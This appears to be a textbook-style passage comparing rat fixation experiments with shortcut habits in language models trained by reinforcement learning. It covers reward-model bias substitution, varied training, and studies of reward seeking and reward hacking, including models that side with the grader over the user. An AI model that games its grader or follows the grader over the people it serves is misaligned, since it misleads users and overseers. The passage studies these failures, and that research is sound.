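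| What earned rewards in the first problem | Rats that kept a fixed response |
|---|---|
| One side every time, the other side never | 38% |
| One side half the time, the other side never | 92% |
| Any consistent response half the time | 58% |

The increase from 38% to 92% supports Wilcoxon, because these groups were meant to differ in how often the rewarded side gave a reward. But partial reinforcement cannot explain the difference between the 92% and 58% groups, because a rat that kept to one side would have been rewarded half the time in both. The 92% group's rate was possibly higher because the other side was never rewarded, so those rats had more reason to choose the same side every time and practised the habit more.

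Waite objects that the group meant to repeat Maier's experiment did not follow his procedure exactly, because rats with a side habit later had to learn a different side instead of a window. The group also produced fewer fixed responses than the 75 to 80% that Maier's method usually did. Waite also argues that rats rewarded on only half of their jumps to one side may still have been frustrated, so the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

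Farber tested whether fear helps maintain such habits. His rats made 100 runs in a T-shaped maze with food on their preferred side, and some received shocks just after the choice point on the last 60 runs. When Farber moved the food to the other side, the shocked rats kept going to their old side longer than the unshocked rats. Another group received the same shocks but was then fed for two ten-minute periods where the shocks had occurred. These rats gave up the habit sooner than the shocked rats that were not fed there. Removing fear may therefore help break a habit that fear maintains, and using shocks to force an animal to respond could make the problem worse.

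#### Guiding the animal by hand

A trainer can also guide an animal to the side it neglects. In an experiment by Feldman, rats working on the insoluble problem chose freely on the first five trials each day. On the last five, the experimenter guided them to make the opposite responses. Only 33% failed to solve the later problem, compared with the usual 75 to 80%.

Guidance may have helped by giving the rats practice with other responses. But it also reduced the number of free trials from 160 to 80, and Maier and Feldman had already found that 80 insoluble trials produced weaker habits than 160. A control group with 80 free trials and no guidance would have distinguished between these explanations.

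In a later experiment, Feldman guided rats to the same side on all 160 trials and rewarded them on half. None kept a fixed response in the soluble problem. Partial reinforcement of a movement is therefore not enough to produce these habits when the rat does not choose the movement. Both experiments used guidance before the problem became soluble, so they are better evidence that guidance can prevent a fixed response than that it can break one.

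### Retraining a language model

The simplest remedy for a language model that always answers A is to shuffle the options and continue training. Mishra and colleagues found that this worked well for some models on maths questions but left a strong preference for A in other subjects. Developers who kept a copy of the model from before the confounded training can avoid the problem by going back to it.

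If the model has almost stopped producing other letters, supervised training may work better than GRPO, because it provides the correct answer regardless of what the model would have written. A developer could start with supervised training and return to reinforcement learning once the model gives all four letters again.

Another option is to change the reward so that the habit earns less. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded a judge only if it was right in both orders, and Yang and colleagues penalised an agent for unnecessary tool calls. Each change targets a particular habit, and the model may come to rely more on some other feature that earns reward.

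### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied this problem in reward models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using scores from a reward model minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They compared λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
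|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

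It is less clear how the penalty did this. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation moved from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to favour. But the penalty could also have removed cautious phrases directly, because they take up tokens, and shorter answers may leave the model less room to recall a fact. The experiment used one model and one reward model, and does not separate these explanations.

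#### Why a benchmark can miss the change

In the type of training that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. The best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp[R(x,y)/β],

where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, and β determines how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model.

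Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer equally often, and β is 1. The reward model scores a long, careful answer at 2.0, a short, confident one at 1.8, and a short, careful one at 1.0. A developer then subtracts 1.0 from the long answer's score.

| Answer | Share before the correction | Share after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 46% | 24% |
| Short and confident | 37% | 53% |
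| Short and careful | 17% | 24% |

The score for the confident answer has not changed, but the model now gives that answer more than half the time because its main competitor scores lower than before. If the reference model had given the confident answer 1% of the time and the other two equally often, the confident answer's share would have risen only from 1.2% to 2.2%. A benchmark that scores the same three answers would give identical results in both cases.

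Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four reference models for which every score on a fixed set of answers is the same, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. After training with the same corrected reward, however, the outcomes differ:

- True quality improves and other unwanted features stay the same.
- True quality improves, but another unwanted feature changes.
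- Another unwanted feature changes and true quality does not improve.
- True quality falls, although no other unwanted feature changes.

To tell these apart, a developer has to examine answers from policies trained with the original and corrected rewards.

The researchers found the same difficulty with a published method for removing length bias. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to many prompts. But the pooled figure did not show that the method had overcorrected the four newest models. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, all four favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

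Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only when they re-evaluated the methods. Another 12 reported improvements in the answers a policy produced, but did not measure enough other features to show that no new bias had replaced the old one. The remaining 13 did not measure the true quality of a policy's answers.

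The researchers advise developers to test a correction with at least two different reference models. They can either train a policy briefly or use best-of-N selection, which draws several answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as correctness. (Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.)

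For a model that used to answer A, the equivalent check is to count how often it picks each of the other letters and measure whether its choices depend on option length or wording. A learner that loses one shortcut may turn to another easy cue instead of the intended rule, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks did.

### Varying the training

Developers can make many shortcuts less useful at once by varying the training tasks, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few levels of the coin game. But varied training also rewards any strategy that works across the tasks, including unintended ones.

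Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that succeed in many environments, such as reward seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does it.

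Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 training episodes. If every episode uses the same kind of task, a habit that works only on that kind can earn a reward in all 10,000. If the developer divides the episodes equally among 100 kinds of task, the habit can earn a reward in only 100 episodes, while a strategy that works on every kind can still earn one in all 10,000. Following the intended rule is one such strategy, and reward seeking is another. Variation alone does not favour following the rule over reward seeking if the grader rewards both equally.

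*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. Sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. The result depends on the assumptions of a toy model and does not show how much variety a real model would need.

The habit of always answering A is different from reward seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. Its example of reward hacking without reward seeking is a boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points, although the boat has no concept of a reward. A model that always picks A may be similar. A reward-seeking model can still behave exactly as intended. For example, it might decide not to cheat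 on a programming test because it expects the grader to notice.

A test for reward seeking therefore needs trials on which the grader rewards one thing and the task or user requires another. Apollo Research and OpenAI created this conflict by training models on synthetic documents that described the preferences of their grader and of another authority. Versions from later in reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning does not always produce it, but a null result in one model cannot show which difference in training was responsible.
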